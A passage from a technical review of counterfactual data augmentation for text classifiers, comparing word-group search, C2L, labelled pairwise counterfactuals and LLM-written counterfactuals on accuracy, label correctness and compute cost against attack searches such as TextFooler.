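The method sometimes changes too few words, because it changes only those on its list. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a review that calls a film interesting and important. Changing only "interesting" to "boring" produces a review that is hard to call positive or negative. If the training data label it negative, "important" appears once under each label. The two slopes for "important" then nearly cancel, as they do for a meaningless word, and the model learns to disregard it.

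Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, split a text's features into edited meaningful ones, unedited meaningful ones and merely correlated ones. Only the edited features differ between a text and its counterfactual, so training discourages the model from using the other two kinds. They call this myopia and blame it for the disappointing results of counterfactual augmentation on texts from new sources. Adding two terms to the training objective, meant to preserve the unedited meaningful features, raised accuracy on such texts by 1.0% to 5.9%.

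Song and colleagues instead search for groups of words to change together. Their candidates are the 20% of the vocabulary ranked most important by integrated gradients, the method Chen and Ji used. In each text, a beam search replaces candidates with their antonyms, or with a blank if they have none, and measures how far the model's probabilities move. It keeps the two best words, tries pairing each with every other candidate, then keeps the two best pairs and extends them to groups of three in the same way. With ten candidates in a text, this takes at most 10 + 18 + 16 = 44 queries, compared with 175 for testing every group of up to three words.

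Song and colleagues train on the three strongest groups with a contrastive penalty similar to BAT's. The model learns how much weight to give each group, which limits the damage from a bad one. When they changed only the most influential word instead of a group, average accuracy fell on all datasets. The method also made BERT more resistant to three word-replacement attacks in most of their tests.

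Word groups solve the problem of incomplete edits, but the search, like an attack, scores them by the model's response. It can therefore pick words the model is sensitive to instead of meaningful ones. If the model relies on "Spielberg", blanking out the name will change its probabilities, and the penalty will then reinforce that reliance.

*C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) tests several replacements for each candidate to reduce such mistakes. A masked language model proposes four words for the candidate's position, and the candidate counts as meaningful only if the classifier's predictions for the four resulting texts are evenly split between the classes. This raised BERT's accuracy on human-edited IMDB reviews from 89.3% to 92.6%. On human-edited sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 54.5%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

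### Generated texts with the wrong label

An edited text needs the correct label, whether the edit was meant to keep the original label or change it. In *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that "This movie is great" loses its positive label when it becomes "This movie is supposed to be great", although no word has been replaced by its opposite. Their generator makes eight kinds of edit, including negations, insertions and reordering, and only some of these change the label.

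People labeled 100 of 1,000 edited movie-review sentences, and a second classifier was trained to label the rest. This classifier takes the original text, its label and the edited text as input, so it can learn which edits change the label. The table shows a RoBERTa sentiment model's error on new edited sentences, averaged over the eight kinds of edit.

| Added training data | Average error |
|---|---|
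| None | 19.2% |
| 100 texts labelled by people | 5.0% |
| The same 100, plus 900 with labels assumed unchanged (reversed for negations) | 7.3% |
| The same 100, plus 900 labelled by the second classifier | 1.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the 100 human labels. Adding 900 texts with assumed labels reversed part of that gain, while adding the same texts with better labels increased it.

The choice of labels also affected the error on ordinary reviews. Assuming that the edited texts kept their original labels raised the error on all six test sets from other sources, for example from 9.2% to 11.3% on IMDB. Letting the original model label the edited texts also raised it slightly on every set. Using the second classifier's labels lowered it on all six, to 7.2% on IMDB and from 20.0% to 12.9% on Amazon reviews.

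But counterfactual training also transfers imperfectly to kinds of edits missing from the training data. When Balashankar and colleagues left out one of the eight kinds, the average error on that kind was 9.4%. This was about half the error without any edited texts in training, but five times the error with all eight kinds.

### New domains and larger models

A model that has learned the right words should do better on texts from new sources. Song and colleagues tested this for BERT on 12 datasets in three groups of four, training on one dataset at a time and testing on all four in its group. Wang and Culotta's method improved the average for 10 of the 12 training datasets, and the overall average by 1.3 points. Results for single pairs ranged from a loss of 4.5 points (trained on electronics reviews, tested on book reviews) to a gain of 7.4 (trained on kitchenware, tested on electronics).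 Word-group search improved all 12 averages, by 0.6 to 9.0 points, though Song and colleagues chose the weight of the contrastive penalty after seeing results on the target datasets.

The size of the benefit also depends on the model. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Automatically Generated Counterfactuals for Sentiment Analysis*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) use a dictionary of positive and negative words to decide what to edit, and a masked language model to propose replacements of the opposite polarity. They discard edited reviews that differ too much from the original. The table shows accuracy on IMDB before and after they added the generated texts. The support vector machine is a linear classifier similar to logistic regression.

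| Model | Ordinary reviews | Human-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 80.0% → 84.8% | 51.0% → 86.1% |
| LSTM | 79.3% → 82.2% | 55.7% → 88.5% |
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 87.4% → 90.6% | 82.2% → 92.2% |
| BERT, 335 million | 91.2% → 91.8% | 93.0% → 94.1% |
| RoBERTa, 355 million | 93.4% → 94.1% | 93.0% → 94.3% |
| XLNet, 340 million | 95.3% → 94.9% | 93.9% → 95.5% |

The smaller classifiers gained between 10 and 35 points on edited reviews, while the three larger ones gained between one and two. With 488 test reviews, one point is about five reviews, so the larger models' gains may be chance. The larger models already handled edited reviews about as well as ordinary ones, so there was little to correct. Much of the excitement about counterfactual augmentation for sentiment therefore comes from results on models that misclassified edited reviews far more often than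 later models do.

BERT's accuracy did improve on new domains, from 80.0% to 84.7% on Amazon reviews and from 84.3% to 87.9% on Yelp. These gains depended on the filter. When Yang and colleagues trained on the edited reviews they would normally discard, accuracy on Yelp fell to 79.0%.

### Counterfactuals written by language models

Most recent work uses a large language model to rewrite the text. The model doesn't need a list of antonyms and can change several words at once, but the rewritten text may not have the intended label.

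In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters write counterfactuals using two prompting methods, then asked 90 people to label samples of 45. Depending on the model and method, the label had changed in 62% to 87% of AG News items and 42% to 73% of movie-review sentences. For SNLI, people reported a change every time. The researchers suspect this is because inserted keywords easily sway readers.

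Other language models judged these texts poorly. Even the best differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points in how often they marked the label as changed. On movie reviews, the models accepted too many counterfactuals, including about 86% of those from one model when people accepted 42%. On AG News they mostly accepted too few. Classifiers with high accuracy on the original task weren't reliable judges either, so a developer can't choose a judge by its accuracy on ordinary text.

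Training on these texts had mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 500 ordinary texts, with and without a counterfactual for each. Adding the counterfactuals raised accuracy on ordinary AG News items from 76.6% to between 77% and 88%. Accuracy on counterfactual AG News items was 30.7% without them and fell with every combination of writer and judge. On movie reviews, accuracy rose on both ordinary and counterfactual texts. The comparison didn't include training on 500 additional ordinary texts, so the gains on ordinary text may come partly from having twice as many training texts.

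*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) lets the language model revise a rewritten text if a classifier doesn't assign it the intended label. Before each revision, the language model receives feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words most important to its prediction, and the process stops at the first success. The table shows a classifier's accuracy after training on counterfactuals from different sources. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the counterfactuals for the last two rows. CGG is an older method that makes a single attempt.

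| Source of counterfactuals | IMDB | IMDB, human-edited | AG News | SNLI | SNLI, human-edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 50.1% | 66.9% | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| People | 92.7% | 91.3% | – | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| CGG | 61.4% | 70.8% | 46.3% | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| iFlip, feedback on important words | 91.3% | 90.3% | 80.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% |

(For SNLI, the writers changed the second sentence of each pair.)

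On IMDB, the generated counterfactuals were almost as useful as human ones. On SNLI, human counterfactuals raised accuracy by 17.5 points and the generated ones didn't raise it at all. The paper calls the advantage of human counterfactuals marginal, which is true only on IMDB. The baselines are also weak. An accuracy of 40.9% on a three-class task is not far above guessing, so a better-trained classifier would probably gain less.

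*Macro* (2026) fine-tunes a stronger model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, on two multilingual datasets. Ordinary data gave most of the available improvement. Counterfactuals from the paper's own method added a little on both datasets, while those from an older method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%.

Both 2026 papers accept a counterfactual when a classifier predicts the intended label. Adversarial augmentation does the opposite, keeping only texts the classifier gets wrong. But a text with the wrong label can pass the papers' check if the classifier relies on a meaningless word, as the free-book sentence in the previous section showed.

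### Cost and precision compared with attack search

Once a developer has a list of meaningful words and their antonyms, generating a counterfactual takes no queries. Building the list with Wang and Culotta's method takes roughly one run of BERT for each occurrence of a candidate word in the training texts. People can also supply a hundred words without any search. By comparison, TextFooler used an average of 488 queries per IMDB review.

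The other methods save less. Yang and colleagues needed about 3.4 seconds for each edited IMDB review, a fifth of the time TextFooler took in Yoo and Qi's test, though they used different hardware and a larger model. Choi and colleagues report 15 to 20 times as many forward passes through BERT as usual, which added five hours to training on SST-2. Word-group search used 44 queries in the example, but it also computes integrated gradients with 50 steps, which takes as much computation as another 150 queries per text.

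A language model with 7 billion parameters does about 64 times as much computation per token as BERT, so reading a review and writing a new version of similar length takes about as much computation as 130 BERT queries. A model with 70 billion parameters would need ten times that. One attempt by the smaller model takes less computation than TextFooler's search on IMDB, but four attempts take more.

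Attacks produce correctly labelled texts more often than counterfactual edits do. Based on human readings, an estimated 96% or so of TextFooler's edited reviews keep their label, though the figure is about 57% for attacks that use masked language models. At most 73% of the movie-review counterfactuals in *Truth or Twist?* had changed their label as intended. Most small edits don't change the label, so an attack that edits the wrong word usually still produces a correctly labelled text. A counterfactual is correct only if the edit changes every word that supports the old label.
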